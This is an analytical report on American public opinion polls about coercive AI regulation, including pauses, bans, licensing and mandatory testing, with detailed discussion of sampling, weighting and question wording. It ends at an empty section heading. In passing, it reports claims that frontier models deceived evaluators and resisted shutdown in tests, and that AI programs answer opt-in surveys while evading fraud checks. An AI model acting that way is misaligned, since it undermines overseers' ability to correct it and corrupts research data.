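# What predicts public support for coercive measures against dangerous AI development

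## What counts as a coercive measure and how support is measured

Coercive measures against AI development are rules that force AI companies and laboratories to stop their work, limit it or submit it for review, backed by penalties, loss of access or, at the extreme, physical force. Since 2023, pollsters, mostly in the United States, have asked the public about many such rules, and majorities have usually supported them. The size of the majority varies considerably with the measure, the alternative offered and the question's wording, so researchers want to know what predicts support, both across measures and across people.

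The rules respond to worries about the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a report by an American advocacy group that runs its own polls, summarizes the dispute. Proponents of regulation point to controlled tests in which frontier models deceived their evaluators and resisted shutdown. They add that the abilities now speeding up drug discovery also make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier to develop, and that failures people can tolerate today would be intolerable in systems that run critical infrastructure or develop their own successors. People who hold this view consider voluntary restraint weak because a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and much of the damage from an accident would fall on people who never dealt with the company.

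Skeptics answer that AI is already giving more people access to legal and medical expertise and letting small businesses work at a scale once possible only for large firms. They argue that premature rules would sacrifice those gains and lose ground to China. Some also worry that officials with power over which models reach the public might use that power badly.

### The measures, from least to most compulsion

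Mandatory testing is the least coercive measure. Developers may train any model they like, but before release they must run safety tests or give the model to a government office that runs them. Testing that companies can decline is not coercive, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) questionnaire distinguishes voluntary from required review.

Licensing goes further because a developer needs officials' approval before training or releasing a system, and officials can refuse. Pollsters often explain licensing by comparing it to the review of new drugs, but the comparison can obscure this power to refuse. The institute's version describes "a formal review process" before wide release and leaves open what happens to a model that fails.

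A compute restriction limits the inputs to AI development by capping chips, data centers or the total amount of computation. A government can do this because training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialized chips in large data centers, which are easier to count than ideas. Developers can work under the cap without permission, but they cannot get approval to exceed it. A local ban on data centers has some of the same effect, although residents may support one for reasons that have little to do with dangerous AI.

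A pause stops development above some level of capability for a time, often until developers meet a safety condition. A ban has no end date unless the question gives one. Polls sometimes call a pause a ban. The AI Policy Institute, for example, uses "ban" for a rule that would make more powerful systems illegal "for the time being", until research shows that they would be safe.

Enforcement against developers abroad comes last because it compels people whose government may never have agreed to the rule. It ranges from export controls, which deny foreign developers chips and software, to sanctions and then sabotage or military force. Unless its members punish outsiders, a treaty on shared standards is milder because each government binds its own companies.

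The order is rough because a license that officials never grant amounts to a ban, and a six-month pause may burden a developer less than a permanent cap on chips. Export controls are a fairly ordinary tool of trade policy, and they rank at the top of the scale only because of whom they restrict.

### How a poll arrives at a percentage

Poll results depend on how the pollster recruited respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from a list that covers most of the population, usually home addresses or telephone numbers. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers who came through social media ads, reward sites or a panel's sign-up page. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared three samples of each kind with 28 benchmarks, mostly from large federal surveys. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability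 panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults on food stamps by 16 points, but both kinds came close on the 2020 presidential vote. The extra error from using volunteers therefore varies by subject, and there is no official count of opinions about AI to measure it against.

Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, dispute that random recruitment still deserves its reputation. They put response rates for the most rigorous probability surveys at about 1.6% to 3.4%, and doubt that the few people who respond resemble the rest. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both probability and opt-in samples. They also object that two of Pew's three opt-in samples came from marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers, and so don't represent the best opt-in polling. This is a fair defense of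 the better opt-in panels, but it offers little support for the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, which recruited respondents through Cint, a marketplace of this kind.

In *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, Bilgen and Dutwin (2026) warn that AI programs now fill in opt-in surveys and pass the checks meant to catch them. Both work for NORC at the University of Chicago, which runs a probability panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that people alarmed by AI-generated answers confuse distinct risks and overstate them. One of these researchers works for a supplier of online respondents.

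Pollsters then weight the sample to match the population. If women make up 52% of the population but 40% of the sample, the pollster multiplies each woman's answers by 1.3 and each man's by 0.8. The AI Policy Institute weights by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote, and gives less weight to people who failed attention checks. Weighting corrects only the imbalances the pollster knows about. Enns and Marshall give the example of a survey that reaches few less-educated people, most of them unusually interested in politics. Giving them more weight makes the sample look more interested in politics than the country is.

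Weighting also costs precision, and the cost shows up in the margin of error. In a simple random sample everyone has the same chance of selection, and the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half. For 1,007 respondents it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007), or about 3.1 points. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2. If weighting accounts for the difference, as seems likely, one can solve the formula for n with a margin of 0.042 and get roughly 545. The 1,007 interviews then carry about as much information as 545 from a simple random sample, because a result in which some answers count double and others half leans on fewer people. Statisticians call the ratio of the two numbers, here about 1.85, the design effect.

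The same calculation works for other polls. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a design effect of 1.67. For three others, the reported margin of error is enough for the calculation: the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), the AP-NORC poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

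| Poll | Type of sample | Respondents | Reported margin | Margin if simple random | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Opt-in | 1,007 | ±4.2 | ±3.1 | about 545 |
| Future of Life Institute | Web panels | 1,004 | ±4.7 | ±3.1 | about 435 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Probability | 1,320 | ±3.48 | ±2.7 | about 790 |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | Probability | 2,140 | ±2.9 | ±2.1 | about 1,140 |
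| Bryson Gillette | Text message and panel | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | no allowance for weighting |

Bryson Gillette weighted its sample too, so its narrow margin reflects a missing adjustment and not a sharper poll.

Estimates for subgroups are much less certain than estimates for the whole sample. The AI Policy Institute interviewed about 340 Republicans and 350 Democrats. With the same design effect, a gap between the parties must reach about ten points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation.

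Even the wider margin assumes random sampling, and volunteers are not drawn at random. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, used to call a margin of sampling error on an opt-in poll "misleading", in a passage quoted by Langer (2026). AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) now allows a measure of precision if the pollster explains the statistical model behind it. The AI Policy Institute lists its weighting targets but no such model, though it does cite a 2023 check in which the polling firm YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar results. Dominitz and Manski (2024) object more broadly that the usual margin covers only sampling error, and propose a "total margin of error" that also includes nonresponse and other errors.

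### What the answer options do

A "not sure" option changes percentages more than most sampling problems do. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned, without offering "not sure", and 1% gave no answer. When Pew asked whether AI would mean more or fewer jobs, it offered "not sure" and 14% chose it. The questions differ, so the option may not explain the whole gap, but people without a firm view clearly use it when they can. Percentages also depend on whether the pollster counts these people. When the AI Policy Institute asked about giving the federal government's AI testing office a permanent basis in law, 64% were in favor, 17% were against and 20% were not sure, so excluding the unsure would raise support to 79%.

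Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured it by randomly showing respondents either a claim about politics or its negation. If wording made no difference, the share believing the claim would be the same in both groups. The shares differed by about 12 points on Cint's platform and about 5 on a better panel. If the bias is equally strong for a claim and its negation, a one-sided statement on Cint would overstate agreement by about half the gap, or six points.

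The AI Policy Institute got its most striking result from an agree-or-disagree question on Cint, where 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Cruz and colleagues tested factual claims, many of them false, and the bias may well be smaller for policies on which people hold real opinions. No plausible correction would reduce 86% to a minority. But if another measure scored lower on a support-or-oppose question, that alone doesn't show that the off switch has more support. Another statement in the series combines two claims, that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should address it, so it is unclear which one respondents had in mind when they agreed.

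### Who asks, and why it can matter

Pew, whose primary funder is The Pew Charitable Trusts, takes no policy positions. The other large general pollsters are Gallup and AP-NORC, a joint center of the Associated Press and NORC. The university surveys are Annenberg's and those of the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Fox News hires a Democratic and a Republican firm to conduct its polls together. Other polls come from groups that take a position on the issue. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for public awareness of AI's risks, and the Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause.

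A poll's sponsor can influence the result by choosing the questions. Pew has long asked about excitement and concern, and Annenberg asks whether government has done too little or too much to regulate AI, but neither question names a specific measure. The AI Policy Institute asks about specific rules, which makes its polls more useful for this subject but also more exposed to the sponsor's choices. Many of its questions include arguments from supporters and critics. In one forced choice, however, mandatory guardrails are presented as a way to prevent bioweapons and loss of human control, while "no regulation" is presented with no benefit, not even faster innovation. Question order may also matter, because respondents reached that choice after a long run of items about the dangers of AI and the need for review.

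In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette first told respondents that many AI researchers expect a rapid jump from expert-level to superhuman systems, perhaps within weeks. People who have never thought about the subject need some description, and this one mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks, but respondents had still just read it when they answered. To address this, AAPOR's code requires pollsters to name the sponsor and the original source of funding, and to publish the exact wording along with any earlier text likely to influence the answers.

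### Three meanings of "predicts"

In the loosest sense, a trait predicts support if groups that differ in the trait also differ in their answers. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. This gap helps in guessing someone's opinion, but it doesn't show that age causes the difference, because older people also differ from younger ones in schooling, employment and use of AI. The pattern may not even hold for a related question. In the Annenberg survey of the same summer, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the country over ten years, compared with only 30% of those 65 and over. The surveys differ in sample and wording, and either could explain the reversal.

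A regression coefficient narrows the comparison to people who are alike on other measured traits. The researcher fits an equation such as

support = a + b₁ × perceived danger + b₂ × trust + … + error

and reads b₁ as the difference in support that goes with a one-unit difference in perceived danger, the other predictors held fixed. To compare predictors measured on different scales, researchers often standardize them. A standardized coefficient of 0.3 would mean that people one standard deviation higher in perceived danger are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations higher in support. This removes some rival explanations, but only those that the survey measured. Nor does it settle direction: someone who wants AI companies reined in for other reasons may come to describe AI as more dangerous.

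Bad data can also produce a spurious coefficient. Cruz and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study in which less-educated respondents seemed the most prone to agreement bias. That result depended on 14 of the 2,055 respondents, whose education was recorded as −3105 on an eight-step scale. Without them, the most educated respondents seemed the most prone. That pattern appeared again on Cint but not on the better panel, and Cruz and colleagues attribute it to careless and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had probably invented their postgraduate degrees.

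To measure an experimental effect, a survey researcher randomly assigns people to groups that receive different texts or questions. The groups are otherwise similar, so a difference in their answers beyond chance must come from what they read. Of the three, only this method directly identifies a cause, but it measures the effect of a particular text on a particular set of people shortly after they read it. Months of news and rival campaigns might have a larger or smaller effect. Some predictors can't be tested this way because researchers can't assign people an age, a party or a lifelong distrust of government.

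## Support for pauses and bans, and how the question changes it

Since 2023, pollsters have described a halt to AI development in many different ways. In polls that asked Americans whether they support or oppose a pause, between 51% and 69% were in favor. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a temporary ban and mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban.

### The main polls since 2023

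The first survey questions followed the open letter of March 2023. On April 3, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Without giving any reason against a pause, it then asked whether they supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 69% supported the pause (41% strongly), 13% opposed it, and 18% were not sure.

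Later that month Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked 2,444 adults a similar question. This version mentioned only "some" technology leaders, added that others disagreed, and included a neutral option. In response, 51% were in support, 25% were opposed, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

Neither question said that a government would enforce the pause. The letter called on researchers to stop, and Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may have pictured developers pausing voluntarily. Strictly, the 2023 figures therefore measure support for a pause, not for a coercive measure. But naming the government may not have changed the answers much. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on an AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 adults from May to July 2023. In that survey, 71.0% supported government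 regulation that slows AI development, and 71.3% supported public campaigns to slow it.

Later pollsters asked about a pause that would last until a condition was met, rather than for six months. In *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, Verasight (2025) asked about a pause on systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place, and found 67% in favor, 16% opposed and 17% not sure. Two months later, Bryson Gillette asked about an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The sponsor's summary, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports 64% support.

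In September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The week after the announcement, the polling firm Data for Progress released a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it.

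The progressive news site Common Dreams reported the result without quoting the question or saying whether it named the two sponsors. Naming them could have raised or lowered support, since both men are well to the left of most voters. The proposal also combines a pause with a ban, so a single figure can't show how many people would accept the pause alone.

Bryson Gillette polled again at the end of that month, asking only about superintelligence, which it described as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. According to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building it. The question was about what companies do, not whether a law should stop them.

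| Poll | Date | Sample | What respondents were asked about | For | Against | Unsure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause, with the letter's warning | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults | The same pause, with both sides' views | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023 | 1,099 adults | YouGov's question | 69% | – | – |
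| Verasight | July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| Bryson Gillette | September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause until proven safe | 64% | – | – |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | September 2026 | over 1,300 likely voters | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | about 7% |

All of these samples are American. Apart from Rethink Priorities' result, the figures for support are within five points of each other, although the pauses differ in length, in what would end them and in which systems they cover. People may have a firm view that doesn't depend on these details, or they may hardly notice the details and be answering a vaguer question about whether AI development should slow down.

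### How much the wording matters

Because YouGov's question gave only the case for a pause, Anthis and colleagues asked it once as YouGov had and once with the critics' view in place of the signatories'. Support was 69.1% with YouGov's wording and 65.9% with the critics' view. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size if different people answered the two versions, and if the same people answered both, some may have repeated their first answer to stay consistent. Both versions asked whether people supported the pause, so the test did not control for a general tendency to say yes.

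Rethink Priorities cites a similar YouGov poll, which had asked three versions of the pause question and found support between 58% and 61%. The version with a short statement of opposition got 60%, so the counterargument made no visible difference there either. It is more puzzling that one of the three versions got at least eight points less support than YouGov's April 3 question, even though both mentioned more than 1,000 signatories.

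Rethink Priorities attributes its lower figure to more neutral wording. That explanation looks weaker given these two tests, in which the critics' case lowered support by three points or not at all. The neutral option can't explain much of the gap either. Support was 18 points lower than in YouGov's April 3 result, but the share taking no side was only six points higher, while opposition was 12 points higher.

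The sample may be a better explanation. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, and adjusted the results for characteristics such as age, sex, education and party. If people on such a site are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and schooling, the adjustment would not correct for that. In the same poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9% in a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier, although Monmouth offered fewer answer options and described AI as computers that think for themselves. This evidence is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to treat 51% as the true figure under fair wording.

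Support can differ between surveys even when the question is worded the same way. Anthis and colleagues asked about a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good or bad experiences, in two 2023 surveys that recruited their samples in the same way. Support was 61.5% in the first and 69.5% in the second. They say the increase could be due to chance, or to the second survey being later in the year or having more questions about risks to humans. An eight-point difference between two polls is therefore weak evidence that the public prefers one measure to another.

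Answer options can produce gaps that look like changes of opinion. In October 2026 the Associated Press and NORC published a poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In the 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues only 48.9% answered "too fast", but 18.6% said they were not sure. Without the unsure, the 2023 figure becomes

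48.9 / (100 − 18.6) ≈ 60%

and most of the 15-point gap disappears.

### Temporary and permanent bans

Support depends much more on whether a halt is permanent than on the arguments. In a 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette asked adults how companies should develop superhuman AI, with answers ranging from as quickly as possible to never. Answers that would stop development at least for now drew 64%, including 30% who wanted a permanent stop. For expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals without exceeding them, 17% said never and another 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety and control.

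The 58% who opposed companies building superintelligent AI in 2026 can't be compared directly with the 30%, because people who would accept superintelligence once someone had shown it to be safe had no obvious way to say so in the later poll. Many of them probably said they were opposed. Opinion may also have hardened over the year. Either way, the 58% doesn't measure support for a permanent ban.

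In the 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, 62.9% supported banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 64.4% supported banning data centers large enough to train it. These figures are close to those for a temporary pause. Respondents seem to accept a ban almost as readily as a pause when they can only accept or reject a proposal, but support for the two differs when a single question offers both.

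### The AI Policy Institute's three choices

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters is the most informative source on this point because it compared three policies in pairs. Under "no regulation", AI companies would face no new rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails" (also called "mandatory standards"), companies would have to build protections against extreme risks into their most advanced models. The "ban" was the institute's temporary ban, in effect a pause on systems more powerful than existing ones until research proved them safe.

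| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

One can combine these three answers only if the same people gave all of them, and all 1,007 respondents appear to have answered each question. The AI Policy Institute split the sample for some topics, according to its method note, but it lists a separate count in the questionnaire beside questions that only some respondents saw, and none of these three has one.

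Anyone whose first choice is the ban must prefer it to standards. Only 21% of the sample said they did, so at most 21% can have said the ban was their first choice. Sampling error could raise that limit to about 24%. If everyone who was unsure between the two actually favored the ban, the limit would be 34%. By the same reasoning, at most 8% can have said no regulation was their first choice.

At least 44% of respondents chose standards both over no regulation and over a ban. At most 22% failed to choose standards over no regulation, and at most 34% failed to choose them over a ban, so 44% would remain even if these two groups did not overlap.

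Support for the ban also depended on the alternative offered. The ban got 63% against no regulation and 21% against standards, so at least two-thirds of the people who chose it in the first question (42% of the sample) did not choose it in the second. The wording of the ban was practically the same in both questions. The institute's summary of the survey reports that support for banning a local data center similarly fell by 19 points when the alternative included safeguards.

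Suppose also that everyone who likes one extreme best likes the other least. The 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation would then consist of the 21% who like the ban best and another 42% who favor neither extreme. The 17% who preferred no regulation would consist of the 8% who like it best and another 9% who favor neither extreme. On this assumption, the people in the middle, who would rather have standards, chose a ban over no regulation by more than four to one.

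One weakness of the design is that none of the three descriptions mentions a cost, although the AI Policy Institute says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Respondents were not told, for example, that a ban might delay new medicines or that standards might slow smaller companies. The winning option was also printed second, as "Option B", in all three pairs, though the institute describes its ordering as neutral. If every respondent saw the options in the printed order, a habit of choosing the last one could have helped the winners, but it would have to be implausibly strong to create a lead of 45 points.

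### Why 82% can agree to wait and 66% reject a ban

Earlier in the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8% disagreed. Later, 66% preferred standards to a ban that would make developers wait for proof of safety. At least 48% must therefore have agreed with the earlier statement and still preferred standards to the ban.

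Some of this agreement comes from the question's format. The agreement bias that Cruz and colleagues measured on Cint would account for about six points if it applied here, which would still leave about three-quarters in agreement. The statement is also only about what companies should not do, so a person can agree with it without wanting to make anything illegal.

The two questions also cover different systems. The ban would apply immediately to anything more powerful than the models of June 2026, while the statement applies only to AI smarter than humans. People who think current models are well short of that might see no reason to stop development now, but they could consistently object to building AI smarter than humans later.

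The description of standards probably matters most. It said that companies would have to prevent AI from "evading human control". Someone who took this at face value could prefer standards because they seemed to meet the condition in the 82% statement while allowing development to continue. But in the institute's account of the debate, proponents of regulation call keeping AI under human control an unsolved problem. If they are right, the question compared a ban with standards that companies can't yet meet.

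Voters who chose standards therefore haven't said what they would want if developers could not meet them. If the government enforced the standards strictly, no company could build a more advanced model until it had a reliable way to control it, so the standards would work much like a pause. If the government accepted a company's best efforts, development would continue. Pollsters could separate these cases by asking what should happen to a model whose makers can't show that it is controllable, but none of the polls discussed here did.

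### A wish to stop, or a refusal to leave AI unregulated

The evidence so far allows a rough ranking of what changes the level of support. Replacing the supporters' arguments with the critics' changed support by about three points, and surrounding questions, timing and chance together changed it by up to eight. The choice of measure mattered about as much when people judged each proposal separately. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, for example, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause. Making the halt permanent cut support from 64% to 30%. Changing the alternative from no regulation to standards had the largest effect, lowering support by 42 points.

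The AI Policy Institute concludes that support for its ban resembles "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". There is a good case for this. When a pollster asks whether people support or oppose a pause, the unstated alternative is whatever exists now, which in the United States has meant no federal AI law, as Mousicos notes. Polls usually find 64% to 69% support for a pause, close to the 63% who chose the institute's ban over no regulation. Many people may be comparing a restriction with no regulation in both cases.

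CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) supports the same reading, since its September 2026 poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Bryson Gillette figures also suggest that many people do not distinguish sharply between slowing and stopping. If all respondents rated both proposals, at least 37% supported both slow development and an immediate pause, because the two levels of support, 73% and 64%, add up to 137%. A person can consistently support both only if they take "pause" to mean something looser than a halt, or if they are thinking of slow development after the pause ends.

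Some of the support may be even less firm. Among the 15% of adults who scored lowest on Bryson Gillette's quiz about current AI, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development. Some probably agreed with whatever they read. Anthis and colleagues found that 72.3% supported banning human-robot hybrids, more than supported banning AI smarter than humans. Few people are likely to have thought hard about hybrids, so part of the support for any such ban may come from unease about strange technology. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that questions on such unfamiliar topics could produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot.

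One sign that people really want to stop AI development is how strongly they hold their views. In the Verasight poll, 36% strongly favored a pause and 5% strongly opposed one. YouGov's figures in 2023 were 41% and 4%. People who were merely going along with the question would more likely have chosen "somewhat". It also supports this view that the critics' arguments had only a small effect, and that only 5% of adults in Bryson Gillette's survey wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. The institute's voters rejected a ban in favor of standards that were supposed to keep AI under control, so their choice doesn't show support for letting development proceed regardless.

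Neither reading fits everyone. Roughly 20% to 30% of Americans seem to want a halt even when they are given an option that lets development continue. A larger group wants developers to show that they can control advanced AI, and cares less about how the law requires it. This would explain why keeping AI under human control is more popular than any particular halt. In the AP-NORC poll Labow describes, eight in ten adults said the government should make such control a priority. People in this group can support a pause when asked one question and standards when asked another without changing their minds.

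The 68% support for the Sanders-Casar proposal is much better evidence of how the bill would fare against inaction than of how it would fare against a competing bill. The institute's results suggest that if opponents offered mandatory standards instead, much of the bill's support would shift to the standards, at least while voters believed they would work.

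## Support for licensing, mandatory testing and limits on computing power

Most American voters want AI companies to show that they can control advanced systems, and a government could require this through testing or licensing. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey asked whether respondents supported or opposed three proposals of this kind, and support ranged from 59% to 71%. Limits on computing power could serve the same purpose, but pollsters have asked mostly about data centers, which people often oppose for other reasons.

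### What developers would have to do, and what exists in 2026

Three bills introduced or circulated in Congress by December 2026 show how much the requirements can differ. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would have independent organizations evaluate the models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act adds licensing, so developers would need approval to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use.

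The SAFE AI Act would also let the federal AI testing office set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could amount to a limit on computing power. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The pause proposed by Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would last until a new regulator had a process for reviewing models.

Existing law requires less of developers. California's frontier AI law requires them to be transparent but doesn't make them wait for approval. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the law's first year. Federal testing is officially voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)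 notes that the order doesn't define which models it covers, and that gaps could appear if major developers decline to take part.

Critics argue that the government has created a licensing system anyway. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from the public. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the release of GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that displeased the administration. It waited until July for permission to launch the model broadly. The center is liberal, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of politics, reaches the same conclusion.

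The arrangement still lacks much of what people would expect from a license. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. In September, six companies signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the pledge as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. By December the White House had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. Someone who supports licensing in a poll may therefore have in mind a quite different system, with published rules and a way to appeal.

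### Support for testing and approval

The AI Policy Institute asked about testing and review in several ways. Its interviews ended on June 11, the day before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, so respondents were not reacting to that decision.

| Question | For more oversight | For less, or opposed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
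| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal review, compared to that of new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

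Support doesn't fall as the measures become more coercive. The most popular item, at 71%, was the bill that would legally require companies to test their own models. The least popular, at 59%, described government experts testing models in cooperation with the companies and didn't mention a requirement. Government-led standards, under which officials would judge whether companies comply, were also near the bottom. Perhaps some voters object less to forcing companies to test their models than to having officials do it.

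The order of the questions could also explain the 12-point gap. The national security item was the first question about AI in the survey. The question about the bill came near the end, after statements about losing control of AI and several descriptions of bioweapons. The same people answered both questions, so sampling error alone can't explain the gap, but the survey can't separate the effect of the proposal from the effect of what they had read in between.

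The choice between required and voluntary review gives better evidence of support for compulsion. Under both options, the government would test the most advanced models before release, and the only difference was whether companies could refuse. Voters preferred required review by 65% to 22%. Support was lower among voters under 35, at 50%, according to the AI Policy Institute.

Comparing AI review with drug approval seems to add little support. Formal review was favored by 68% when the introduction mentioned how officials review new drugs and by 65% in a question that didn't mention this. The first question was a forced choice and the second asked people to support or oppose, so even this small difference may have nothing to do with drugs. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) reports that almost three in four adults in the Future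 of Life Institute's 2025 survey supported regulation "like pharmaceuticals". This appears to be the same item as the 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development. If so, the figure combines views about approval and speed.

None of the questions in the table specified that officials could reject a model. A poll that the AI Policy Institute conducted for the news site Transformer in early 2025 came closer to testing support for licensing. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% supported safety requirements together with approval from a government board before deployment, 7% preferred no regulation, and 20% were unsure. When the institute offered mandatory standards without the board in June 2026, 78% supported them, 8% preferred no regulation, and 14% were unsure. Including the board therefore didn't increase support for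 no regulation, though it may have made a few people less certain. The comparison is rough because the polls were more than a year apart, and the alternative in both was no rules. A better test would offer mandatory standards with and without the board.

Other pollsters have found similar levels of support. Public Citizen cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% said that independent experts should conduct safety tests. In the same survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, so support was high even when the question mentioned a drawback. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), an October 2026 Harris poll for a Harvard center found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. A 2023 poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute found only 56% support for a federal agency. Opinion may have changed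 over those three years, but the word "bipartisan" could also explain some of the difference. Public Citizen campaigns for stricter rules and collected these polls to make that case, so the lack of low figures in its list is little evidence that other polls haven't found them.

### Why support for testing varies less than support for bans

Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the institute's questions, including one that offered a choice between standards and no regulation. Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI ranged from 21% to 63%.

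Much of this follows from mandatory standards being a middle option between a ban and no regulation. Voters in the middle choose standards whichever extreme a pollster offers as the alternative. People who want a ban also choose standards over no regulation, and people who want no rules choose them over a ban. Changing the alternative therefore lowered support for standards by only 12 points, whereas the ban lost voters in the middle once they could choose standards.

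The design of the questions also keeps the range of support for testing narrow. Every forced choice about review offered an alternative with less oversight. No question asked people to choose between testing and a pause. A pause would attract some of the people who now choose testing because it is the strictest option available. The option with more oversight always came second in the printed questionnaire. Respondents also answered six similar questions in a row, and some may have repeated their earlier answers.

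These habits can't explain why different organizations, using different questions, keep finding about 70% support. A more likely reason is that supporting review commits people to very little. People who expect nearly every model to pass can support it as a sensible precaution, while those who expect most to fail can support it as a way to stop dangerous development. A ban doesn't leave room for both expectations because it decides the outcome in advance. Support for licensing might vary much more if pollsters described its effects, such as officials keeping a popular model off the market for a year.

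More than one survey has found high support for standards, at least when the alternative is no regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails to no regulation.

### Three different limits on computing power

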